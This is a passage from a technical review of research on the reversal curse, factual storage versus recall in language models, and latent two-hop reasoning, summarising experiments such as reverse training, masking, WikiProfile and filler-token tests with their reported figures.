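If models lack the reverse direction because training never taught it, then training on it should fix the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once as written and once with its parts in reverse order. The results depended heavily on how they divided the text into parts.

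In one experiment, models learned links between invented names made of code words. With ordinary training, they scored 0% on held-out reversals. Reversing the text word by word raised the score to 95.8% when names had two words, but only to 2.0% when they had five, because it also scrambled the names. Reversing the order of the names but keeping each name intact gave 100% at every length. Cutting the text at random into chunks of up to five words and reversing the order of the chunks worked just as well, and it didn't require a program to find the names.

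In the test with invented biographies, the models read a person's details and had to give either the full name or only the last name.

| Training text | Full name | Last name only |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Also reversed word by word | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Also reversed with names intact | 99.0% | 0.3% |

Training on text reversed word by word taught the model to produce the last name first, so it could give the last name but could not go on to complete the full name correctly. When the reversal kept names intact, the model could write the full name but almost never the last name alone. Anyone who asked that model only for the last name would conclude that it did not know who the person was.

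All of these models scored about zero when given only a birth date. Golovneva and colleagues attribute this to the name coming after all of the details in the reversed biography, so that the model linked it to the details as a group rather than to each one.

Fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight model on text reversed in random chunks helped it answer questions in the reverse direction about the celebrities that Berglund and colleagues invented. Its accuracy rose from 0% to 99% for name-first facts and from 4% to 70% for description-first facts. Results for real celebrities were much weaker. A 1.4-billion-weight model that saw reversed text throughout pretraining named a parent's famous child at least once in ten attempts for 10.4% of the questions, compared with 3.9% for a model trained with the same amount of computation on ordinary text.

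### Predicting in every direction

Another way to supply the reverse is to change what the model has to predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) was an early attempt to trace part of the problem to the training objective. In masked training, the software hides some tokens in a text and the model predicts them from the tokens on both sides. When A is hidden in "A is B", the model has to predict A from B, and the resulting weight update is the mirror image of the one in the hand calculation.

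A model can see both members of a pair during training and still fail to recall one from the other. Kitouni and colleagues trained models on pairs of short token sequences, then tested whether they could produce each sequence from the other. Models trained to predict the next token scored 100% forwards and 0% backwards. Models trained with a fixed share of the tokens masked scored only 21% and 22%, probably because the mask often left part of a multi-token answer visible, so the model rarely had to produce the whole answer. When the share varied at random between none and all, the model scored 100% in both directions. On the invented biographies, a model trained with the varying mask could name 68% of people from their birth dates. That accuracy kept rising long after the forward accuracy had reached 100%, as one would expect if the model had to learn each direction separately.

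A model might pass such tests by assuming that every relation runs both ways, which would be wrong for "Alice likes Bob". Kitouni and colleagues therefore trained models on chains of three items, where swapping the items in a link gives a wrong answer. The model with the varying mask made no such mistakes. But on Wikipedia text the benefit was small. For models with 100 million weights, the varying mask raised reverse accuracy from 4.3% to 7.9% and lowered forward accuracy from 14% to 11%.

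Coda-Forno and colleagues tested more directly what makes masking work. They used BERT-Large, a model built for masked training, and Gemma-3 4B, which predicts the next token. To give Gemma a similar task, they showed it each sentence with some words hidden and trained it to write the full sentence. On reversals of the invented celebrity facts, BERT scored 86.4% and Gemma 45.0%. The gap is weak evidence about which method is better, since the models differ in size and design.

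They then changed only which words the software could hide. It could still hide the relation or the second name, but not the first name, which is what a reverse question asks for. Reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run this test. The training text still showed both names together, and BERT could still read in both directions, but neither was enough without training to predict the first name.

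To see how the successful models stored the facts, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared internal activations for 20 facts and their reverses. If a fact and its reverse shared a representation, their activations should be more alike than those of two unrelated facts, but they were far apart. They also tested whether reversing a fact changed the activations in a consistent way, by training a simple classifier to tell reversals from switches between different facts. In Gemma, the classifier couldn't tell a reversal from a switch to an unrelated fact, and in BERT it confused reversals with switches to other facts about the same subject. This suggests that the models store the two directions separately, although a classifier limited to linear patterns would miss a more complicated link.

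Diffusion language models, which start from hidden tokens and fill them in over several rounds, apply masked training at a much larger scale. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) examined two of them, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, by hiding both the subject and the object of a fact. They then put back selected internal states from a run in which the subject was visible, to see which restored the right answer. In LLaDA, the first attention layer moved the wording of the relation to the subject's position, and the next eight feed-forward layers looked up the fact there. Restoring these parts together recovered 94% of the lost probability. When the object was visible and the subject hidden, the same process ran from the object. A next-token model can't do this with "A is B" because it processes A before it reaches the relation.

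Yet these models also seem to store the two directions separately. When methods for editing facts in a model's weights were adapted from next-token models, the edits changed answers to forward prompts but not to reverse questions. If the models stored each fact only once, a forward edit should have changed the reverse answer too. Guo and colleagues made a separate edit for each direction, which raised accuracy on reverse questions about the edited facts from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream.

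### Getting the reverse without teaching it

All of these fixes show the model the reverse in some form. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, tested whether a transformer could learn to infer the reverse without seeing it. They replaced names with one learnable vector for each person or thing, then trained the model on many facts in both orders and on the rest in only one. Ordinary transformers ranked the right answers for the missing order near the top, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98, and a single layer was enough. This measure averages scores of 1 for a right answer in first place, 1/2 for second place, 1/3 for third and so on.

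This is hard to reconcile with a broad reading of the 2024 proof, in which seeing facts in both orders didn't help. The results may differ partly because the proof for the two-name model fixes the vectors. If training can move them, a model could store "A's wife is B" by moving B's vector to where a general "wife" step leads from A. A "husband" step from B would then lead back to A. Wang and Sun also used thousands of entities and three million training steps, far more than in the 24-layer experiment. So the proof explains why the curse arises under its assumptions, but it doesn't show that transformers in general can't reverse facts.

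When Wang and Sun gave each entity a two-token name instead of its own vector, accuracy fell to 0.0%. They suggest two reasons. First, a model represents a name in its lower layers when reading it but in its upper layers when about to write it, and nothing makes the two representations match. Second, similar names activate some of the same units, so learning about one entity changes the representation of another. They call this a binding problem because the model fails to connect different appearances of the same entity.

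To test the first reason, the researchers had the model predict the representation it would form on reading the answer, instead of the answer's tokens. Reversal then worked, though less well in deeper models and when more people shared a first or last name. Adding a memory layer that kept similar names separate improved the results further, but made no difference in a model that still predicted tokens. The experiments support both explanations, although the researchers had to build in where each name began and ended.

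Ma and colleagues found a remedy that needs no change to the model. Their "identity bridge" adds sentences to the training data that contain no new information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". They proved that for a one-layer transformer these sentences can be enough to produce the reverse of a trained fact. The proof depends on the weights being a product of two trained matrices, because gradient descent then tends towards solutions with a small nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values), which favours simple patterns.

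A simplified case with one pair of names shows the idea. Let the columns of a table stand for the inputs A and B, and the rows for the answers A and B. The forward fact requires a 1 for answer B after input A, and the reverse is an unknown *t*:

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer A** | 0 | *t* |
| **Answer B** | 1 | 0 |

The nuclear norm of this table is 1 + |*t*|, which is smallest when *t* is 0, so the model doesn't learn the reverse. Adding the identity sentences changes both zeros to ones. The norm is then √5, or about 2.24, when *t* is 0, but only 2 when *t* is 1, so the lowest-norm fit to the forward fact and the identities includes the reverse.

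Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100 invented marriages. Plain identity sentences failed, and the model often learned to repeat the name in the question. The method worked when they wrote the identity as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and included six copies of the sentence naming Alice's husband. The model then answered about half of the reverse questions correctly, although it had never seen Alice's name as the answer to a question about Bob. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers and 10% when they were three tokens long, which fits the view that multi-token names are a large part of the difficulty.

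The experiment was small, and its success depended on the wording and on training settings such as weight decay, which keeps the weights small. But it shows that a next-token model can derive a reverse fact it was never taught, so the reversal curse isn't an absolute limit on such models.

### Whether the reverse was there before the cure

A fix could work by uncovering a link from B to A that was already in the weights or by adding one. Most of the evidence suggests that it adds one. Masking failed completely when it gave models no practice at predicting the first name, and reversed text taught them only the form of the name that appeared in it. If a usable link had already existed, less specific training should sometimes have been enough to bring it out. A model that has seen a fact in only one order probably has no such link.

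The forward link can still contain enough information to answer the reverse question. By Bayes' rule,

*P*(A | B) = *P*(A) *P*(B | A) / Σ *P*(A′) *P*(B | A′),

where the sum runs over every candidate A′. Suppose there are 30 equally likely celebrities, and a model gives a certain description a probability of 50% after the right name and 0.1% after each of the others. The rule then makes the right name about 95% likely. An outsider can do this calculation by running the model once for each name, much as models seem to do themselves with multiple-choice options. An auditor who suspects that a model has learned a fact in one order will therefore get further by trying candidate names in forward questions than by repeating the reverse question.

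Training data often contains real facts in both orders, though one order is more common. When Kitouni and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on Wikipedia passages, its accuracy on reverse questions was about 5% both before and after, which suggests that its pretraining data included some of the facts in reverse order. A deployed model that fails a reverse question may therefore have a weak link from B to A, or none at all.

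## Real facts in deployed models: what they store and what they can recall

Experiments with invented facts show that word order can prevent a model from recalling a fact, but they don't show how often this happens with facts people ask about. To study those, researchers have to test commercial models without access to the training data, so they can only compare a model's answers to different questions about the same fact.

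### The celebrity-parent test

Berglund and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2023. They asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film site IMDb. It named a parent correctly 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 child-parent pairs. When they gave GPT-4 the parent's name from each pair and asked for the child, it answered correctly for 33% of the pairs.

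The 79% covers all the celebrities, but the 33% covers only pairs in which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so its forward score on those pairs is 100% by construction. The test therefore could not find facts that GPT-4 recalled only in reverse, from parent to celebrity. However, the 33% is a generous count, because one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. A chart in the same paper puts the reverse score at 28%.

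The same pairs test Llama-1 more fairly, because they were chosen based on GPT-4's successes and Llama-1 could fail in either direction. At every size, Llama-1 gave a much higher probability to the correct parent than to the correct child. Some selection bias remains, because if GPT-4 can recall the parent from the child's name, most web pages that state the relationship probably name the child first, and Llama-1 presumably learned from similar pages.

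The list also started from famous children, whose parents are mostly obscure. In *Distilling Directional Verification*, Seo and Lim (2026) measured how well open models with 7 or 8 billion weights could pick out true parent-child pairs using sentences that began with the child or with the parent. When the child had an English Wikipedia article, sentences that began with the child worked better, whichever of the two the question asked for. Seo and Lim then collected 1,024 pairs in which only the parent had an article, and sentences that began with the parent worked better. The two sets also differ in era and in the kinds of names, so fame may not be the only cause. But the result fits the idea that texts usually start from the better-known person, which would make it hard for a model to recall Tom Cruise from the name of his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer.

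### Testing 2,150 facts from Wikipedia

In 2026, Calderon and colleagues ran a much broader test, applying their definitions of "encoded" and "known" to 13 models from Google and OpenAI. To build their benchmark, WikiProfile, they started with 10,000 Wikipedia pages. They used Gemini-2.5-Pro to pick out names, dates and other details that a reader could not easily guess from the preceding text, and to write questions about them. They dropped a fact if a web search turned up more than one good answer to any of its questions, which left 2,150 facts.

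Each fact has ten questions: the two priming tasks, the four open questions and a multiple-choice version of each open question. One fact is about the Scottish band Love and Money. In a priming task, the model reads the start of the band's article, up to "along with bassist", and has to name Bobby Paterson. In a forward question, it has to identify the bassist who formed the band with three former members of Friends Again, and in a reverse question, the band Paterson formed with them.

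Every model answered each question eight times with written reasoning and eight times without, for about 4.5 million answers. Gemini-2.5-Pro graded them, and a second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample. The table gives results for six of the models.

| Model | Encoded | Known without written reasoning | Known with or without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
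| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 26% of the facts without knowing them directly, and GPT-5 did so for 34%. Written reasoning cut these shares to 11% and 12%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the strongest models now make most of their errors on facts they have stored. Making a model larger does not by itself fix these recall failures. In the Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion weights reduced the share of facts that the model did not encode from 85% to 23%, but raised the share that it encoded but did not know, even with written reasoning, from 13% to 32%.

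The models stored nearly as many obscure facts as popular ones, but the obscure facts were much harder to recall. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without written reasoning, it could recall only 63.3% of the obscure facts it encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Earlier researchers had usually attributed errors about rare facts to a lack of storage capacity. The 63.3% figure is more relevant to an auditor, since the facts worth auditing for are seldom popular.

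### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

Some of the gap arises because a fact needs one success to count as "encoded" but four to count as "known". Without written reasoning, GPT-5 could answer both forward questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for only about 65%. If knowing a fact required only the forward questions, GPT-5's failure rate on encoded facts would fall from about 35% to 17%.

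Of the encoded facts that GPT-5 did not know, it failed only the reverse questions for about half, only the forward questions for about a quarter, and both for the rest. Reversed word order is the largest single source of failure, but GPT-5 also failed to recall many facts in the order in which Wikipedia gives them.

The priming tasks are also easier because the passage, typically about 100 words long, contains more clues than the question. In the Love and Money example, it names the band's home city and three other members, any of which might prompt Paterson's name. The passage is meant to help, because the tasks test whether the weights contain the fact at all. But a model may occasionally work out the answer from the passage, so the encoding figures could be a little high. And an auditor who doesn't already have the passage can't use it to get the fact out.

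Both priming tasks also ask for the same answer as the forward questions. Calderon and colleagues left out a reverse version because the passage would often contain the answer, which is frequently the title of the page. Counting only encoded facts therefore favors forward questions. Reverse questions were still harder when the researchers repeated the comparison on all facts and then separately for each type of answer, such as people and places. The penalty is real, but calling a fact "encoded" means only that the model can get from the first item in the text to the second.

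### Whether recognition shows a stored reverse link

The reverse penalty disappeared when the models chose from four options. Nine of the 13 did better on reverse questions than on forward ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model with no link from B to A should struggle with reverse questions in any format. They infer that the models have stored the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a problem of recall.

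But forward links may be enough to choose the right answer from a list, as they seemed to be when Lin and colleagues had models choose among the names of invented celebrities. The options for the band Paterson formed are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model can recall each band's bassist, which requires only forward links, and choose the band whose bassist is Paterson. It can also rule out Friends Again, which is listed in the question as the other members' former band.

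Forward checking would also explain why the options made reverse questions slightly easier than forward ones. The right option in a reverse question often has its own Wikipedia page, so the model has probably learned a lot about it to compare with the question.

Seo and Lim tested how well forward links can recover real facts. For each of 512 parents, they listed 64 possible children and measured the probability the models assigned to the parent's name after the words "[candidate]'s parent is". The candidate with the highest average score was a true child for 87.9% of the parents when the wrong names were random, and for 71.3% when they were similar names. When the candidates were the researchers' full list of names, the method still found a true child for 66.2% of the parents. Yet the same models rarely named a true child when completing "[parent]'s child is".

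This experiment shows that forward links contain enough information to identify an answer that the model can't produce, so a good multiple-choice score is weak evidence of a reverse link. But the researchers' software compared the scores, so the experiment doesn't prove that a model makes the same comparison internally when it answers a multiple-choice question.

There is some evidence for reverse links too. Seo and Lim also scored each candidate name after "[parent]'s child is", correcting for names that are common. This found a true child for 73.4% of the parents when the wrong candidates were random names and 55.9% when they were similar names, compared with about 2% for guessing. Shared surnames must explain part of this, and the rest could come from texts that mention the parent first. Calderon and colleagues may therefore be right that models hold weak reverse links for many real facts,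 but their multiple-choice results can't establish this.

### Helping the model to start its answer

A list of options gives the model the whole answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) instead put only the first token of the correct answer at the start of the model's response and let the model continue. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English trivia questions whose answers had at least two tokens. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model.

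A correct first token is also a clue to the answer, since someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the fact. To control for this, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two cities, and tried the start of each answer on both questions. They matched the two starts by the probability the model had given them beforehand, and used only questions where the right start was not among the model's likely candidates. The four models they tested continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. So the models do recognise some correct beginnings that they would not have produced, but the effect is modest.

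Giving the model the first character as a hint is also hard without knowing the answer. When the researchers had Llama-3.1 8B start its answer with each of 36 possible characters, the answers included a correct one for two-thirds of the questions. Choosing among them by the model's confidence helped little, because the model was usually more confident in its own wrong start.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, found that models can produce many correct answers that are too improbable to appear regularly. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to train three open models to answer factual questions without written reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rose from 30.2% to 46.4%, and the average relative gain across models and tests was about 27%. Because the training did not contain the tested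 facts, most of the gain probably came from facts the models had already stored. The original models could usually produce the same answers within 256 attempts.

An auditor can make 256 attempts too, but has no easy way to pick the right answer from them. Taking the most common of 32 answers barely improved accuracy in Yang and colleagues' tests. Training did not help on SimpleQA, a harder test on which the models were rarely right before training.

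Further training can also make recall worse. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning a model on questions from one specialised field cut its score on the trivia test TriviaQA from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed the same or rose slightly. This suggests that the model still held the facts but could no longer recall them. The comparison cannot confirm this, however, because the multiple-choice tests cover different facts from TriviaQA.

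### What written reasoning recovers

In WikiProfile, written reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning-trained models encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they did not encode. Reasoning helped most where recall had been weakest. For GPT-5, it added 19 percentage points on reverse questions and 12 on forward ones, narrowing the gap from 9 points to 2. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20.1 points on obscure facts and 11.3 on popular ones.

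GPT-5's reversal problem therefore almost disappears on these facts when it can reason in writing before answering. This doesn't show that it had stored the reverse links, because reasoning lets a model list candidates and check each one in the forward direction. Gekhman and colleagues noticed that models often list candidate answers when reasoning about factual questions.

Some of the recovered facts may also be due to luck. A model that narrowly fails one of the four questions could pass on a second try without improving. The figures for facts known "with or without" reasoning count such gains but don't subtract facts that the model knew directly and then missed when it reasoned. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that this slightly overstates performance. But luck can't explain the whole effect, because the reasoning-trained models also became more consistent, giving the right answer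 in more of their eight attempts. Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to reason and not trained to, produced at least one correct answer more often but became less consistent.

Gekhman and colleagues measured how much reasoning increases the number of questions a model can answer. They counted a question as answerable if any of up to 100 attempts succeeded. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-32B nearly doubled the share of answerable questions on a verified version of SimpleQA. The researchers found no sign that the benefit was greater for questions that need several steps, so reasoning seems to have helped mainly with recalling the fact.

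In one of their examples, Gemini-2.5-Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning. When it could reason, it listed the kings in order and arrived at Birendra. The researchers then switched reasoning off and gave the model facts from its earlier reasoning, leaving out the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. The model again answered correctly, but it failed when they replaced the facts with meaningless text of similar length. In this case, recalling the earlier kings helped the model recall the next one.

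Gekhman and colleagues also measured how much false facts in the reasoning hurt accuracy. On the SimpleQA questions, 41.4% of the reasoning texts whose facts were all correct led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Hard questions probably produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which accounts for some of the difference. But a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

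A model that fails to recall a fact with reasoning switched on may still hold that fact. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models do not, by default, reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. They compared four such models with and without an instruction to think step by step. The instruction improved the models' performance on trivia, although they don't need it for mathematics. Reinforcement learning on factual questions also improved their recall.

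### What unknown training data leaves open

Without the training data, researchers can't tell how often a model read a fact or in what order. WikiProfile takes its forward direction from a Wikipedia page, but other pages may state the same fact in reverse. GPT-5 may therefore answer a reverse question correctly because it learned the fact in that direction, and it may fail because of the reversal curse or because the fact was rare in training. Page views are only a rough guide to how rare a fact was. Because of this uncertainty, Berglund and colleagues called their conclusions about celebrities tentative.

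The same uncertainty affects the debate about recognition. A few training sentences that state a fact in the reverse order could leave a link strong enough for choosing among options but too weak for answering an open question. Forward checking would produce much the same scores. To separate the two explanations, researchers could search the public training data of a model such as OLMo 2, which Seo and Lim used, for facts that appear in only one order. They could then test whether the model still recognises the reverse.

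It is also unclear how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. The newest models in WikiProfile are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and the studies by Sok and by Seo, both from October 2026, used smaller open models from older families. Nobody appears to have published WikiProfile results for newer frontier models, although Calderon and colleagues put the cost at about $500 per model. The trend is hard to guess because GPT-5.2 encoded fewer of the facts than GPT-5 and also knew fewer, with or without written reasoning.

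## Questions that join two separately learned facts

Each question in WikiProfile concerns a single fact. Many useful questions depend on two facts, which the model may have learned from unrelated documents. Researchers call these two-hop questions. Evans, for example, asks who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The first hop leads from Swift to 1989, and the second from 1989 to Camilo José Cela.

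A model that writes out its reasoning can recall one fact and then use it to find the other. If it has to answer immediately, it must do both steps in a single pass through its layers.

A language model runs through its layers in a fixed order, so it has to retrieve the first fact in an earlier layer than the second. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out that if the Nobel winners are stored in layer 10 and Swift's birth year in layer 20, the model retrieves the year too late to look up who won that year. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, the order would be right about half the time, so this problem alone should leave accuracy near 50%.

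The result of the first hop also has to be in a form that the second can use. In the two-name model that explained the reversal curse, each name has a vector *v* for when the model reads it and a vector *u* for when the model scores it as an answer. Training on "A B" makes the model turn *v*(A) into something close to *u*(B). Suppose a second layer has learned "B C" from a similar training step. If it receives *u*(B) from the first layer instead of *v*(B), that step changes C's score by

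η × [*u*(C) · (*u*(C) − *ū*)] × [*v*(B) · *u*(B)].

The last bracket is close to zero unless B's two vectors align, and training on the separate facts does not align them. Balesni and colleagues suspect that this kind of mismatch causes many of the failures in real models. The model avoids the mismatch when it writes B down.

### Acting on a description of a chatbot

Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested whether models could act on facts learned only from descriptions. They invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. For example, Pangolin answers in German, and Aardvark gives a country's international calling code. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of the chatbots, with no example answers from these seven, then asked how each chatbot would answer a question. For Pangolin, the model had to reply in German to an English question, without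 writing out any reasoning.

In the two-hop version, the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot. The model had to combine "Latent AI makes Pangolin" with "Pangolin answers in German", two facts that appeared in separate documents.

| Fine-tuning data | Prompt names | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chatbot | 2% |
| 300 copies of each description | Chatbot | At most 6% |
| 300 paraphrases of each description | Chatbot | 17% |
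| Paraphrases, plus documents about the companies | Company | 9% |

The first three rows are for the largest GPT-3, and the last is for LLaMA-13B, the best model on the two-hop test. The researchers attribute the difference between 2% and 6% to noise in the automatic grading. Adding paraphrases improved the results, but adding examples of other chatbots at work without paraphrases did not.

The 9% is an average over very different tasks. With one prompt, GPT-3 models answered most of the two-hop test questions in German. The prompt was in English and mentioned neither Pangolin nor German, so this is very unlikely to be chance, and the models did join some facts.

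Accuracy rose with model size in both the GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 families. Small models were also worse at the tasks when the instructions were in the prompt, so part of the gain came from larger models being better at the tasks. Recalling the descriptions was much easier, and even the smallest models learned to do it. Stating a description without acting on it is the opposite of acting on a fact without being able to state it. An auditor who gets a model to say that Pangolin answers in German still doesn't know whether the model would answer in German when acting as Pangolin.

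Further training can turn a weak tendency to act on a description into a strong one. The researchers trained LLaMA-7B on the descriptions and then rewarded it for positive film reviews, with a reward about ten times larger for writing in German. The English prompt did not mention German. After 500 training steps, the model wrote in German 88% of the time. A model that had not read about Pangolin never discovered the larger reward.

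### Two invented facts

The chatbot test requires a model to join two facts and also carry out a task. Balesni and colleagues tested the joining alone. They invented 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing". They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 30 wordings of each fact, then asked two-hop questions such as where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both directly and with the steps written out, so the models had plenty of practice with such questions before being tested on the other 243.

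The models could recall the separate facts and answered well when they wrote out the steps, but without written reasoning, all four scored no better than chance. In Llama and Qwen, the two models whose probabilities the researchers could check, the right city was about as improbable as a city taken from another question. Similarly, Daphne Barrington's name was no more probable than a random name after her description.

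They then tried to remove the two obstacles inside the model. To put the facts in the right order, they trained Llama's lower layers on the marriages and the next group of layers on the birthplaces. Accuracy stayed near chance. They also rewarded the model for representing the spouse in an intermediate layer when it read a two-hop question. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones. The second experiment is less conclusive because it did not reward the model for using the spouse's name in another lookup.

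Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, got similar results with invented people and their birth years. They trained Llama 2 13B on pairs of facts, either separately or next to each other. For comparison, they also put the facts in the prompt. The table shows accuracy on the three simpler tasks.

| Facts given | Question | Guessing | Trained separately | Trained together | In the prompt |
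|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth years of Y and Z | Are Y and Z the same age? | 50.0% | 50.8% | 51.8% | 100.0% |
| Birth year of X; X and Y are the same age | When was Y born? | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 100.0% |
| X and Y are the same age; so are X and Z | Are Y and Z the same age? | 50.0% | 50.5% | 52.5% | 89.3% |

Training on solved examples did not help much. Hu and colleagues then trained the model to write down the relevant facts before answering. This improved accuracy on the first task, but accuracy on the other two stayed at chance. They conclude that the model has particular trouble retrieving relations between people.

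The reversal curse may explain part of this. In the second and third tasks, the dataset gives the relation as "X was born in the same year as Y", but the model has to start from Y and recall X. In the first task, it only has to recall a birth year from each name, which is the direction it learned. If the training sentences kept to that order, the model could fail even when it writes out its reasoning, because one step runs backwards, and the failure would not be specific to relations.

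### When the facts share a document

Putting the facts together barely helped Hu's models, but it did help Balesni and colleagues' models. When each training document gave both the marriage and the birthplace, Llama 3 8B could immediately answer some of the held-out questions. Separating the two facts with a few details about the couple did little harm. When facts about ten other couples came between them, accuracy fell to chance, although the model still gave the right city a somewhat higher probability than a random one.

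The model may succeed here without joining two facts. In a document that mentions Russ, then Hay, then Showing, the model can learn to predict Showing directly from Russ. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation and note that it applies only if the city, Showing, comes after Russ's name.

It would also account for Hu's results. Two of Hu's tasks ask for a yes or no that appears nowhere in the passage, so there is no direct link to learn. In the task about Y's birth year, the facts list the year before Y, so a direct link would run in the wrong direction. For an auditor, a correct two-hop answer is therefore good evidence of joining only if the two facts are unlikely to have appeared together in training.

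### One invented fact and one real one

Balesni and colleagues got a very different result when only the first fact was new. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person named Nadia Hassan-Virtanen likes the programming language Scala best, then asked who created her favourite language. The model had already learned in its main training that Martin Odersky created Scala. No document could have linked Hassan-Virtanen to Odersky, because the researchers made her up for the experiment.

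Over 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled the new fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time. Two-hop questions require both facts, so a model that joined them perfectly would have scored about 65%. Without written reasoning, the model scored about 20%, nearly a third of that maximum. Some of its correct answers were lucky guesses, but accuracy was clearly above chance.

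The same model had scored at chance with two invented facts. The researchers ruled out differences in paraphrasing, learning rate and the number of passes through the data, but found no firm explanation. The mismatch between reading a name and producing it may be the reason. Scala appears in a great many texts, both as the answer to a question and as its subject, so the model has had many chances to learn a representation that works in both roles. Hay, however, appeared in only two facts and one two-hop question.

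The experiment covered only cases where the new fact came first and the old one second. Balesni and colleagues say the result shows that a model can join two facts if it learned one of them in its main training. Neither their data nor the explanation based on familiar names shows whether a model can also go from a familiar fact to a new one.

### Real facts and memorised answers

Tests with two real facts need no fine-tuning, but success is harder to interpret because a model may have read the answer to the whole question or guessed a common answer. Balesni and colleagues tested 19 commercial and open models on questions such as who founded the record label of the band The Centurians. They counted only questions for which the model knew both facts, and dropped those it could answer with part of the question missing. Without written reasoning, many models scored zero in most categories even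 though they knew both facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, also excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used numbers to link facts that nobody would normally mention together. One question is who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. To answer, the model has to recall that rubidium is element 37, add 1900, and recall the winner for 1937.

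Greenblatt chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. He also avoided steps that a model might handle as a single familiar phrase. For example, "the 17th US president" is so closely tied to Andrew Johnson that a question about that president's birthday is more like a one-hop question. As a check, he tested Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 99.7% on the separate facts and 96.8% on the full questions with written reasoning. The table shows the scores of three other models without written reasoning.

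| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |

All models were at or near chance on four hops. The Gemini scores are slightly less certain, because Google does not let users turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt started the model's answer for it and marked a response wrong if it included any reasoning. He estimated a bit less than a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

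The results for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 also depend on filler, the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Filler contains no information about the answer, but gives the model more tokens over which to compute. It raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46% to 60% and Opus 4's from 17% to 31%. Repeating the question several times worked about as well. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt found a smaller benefit in mathematics, where filler raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%. In earlier research, models released before 2024 did not benefit from filler.

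Another of Greenblatt's tests shows that the difficulty lies mainly in using one recalled fact to find another. Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% when it had to add two recalled numbers, such as uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death, which it can look up in parallel. Its score fell to 7.3% when it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum of two such numbers. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 89.0% to 36.0%.

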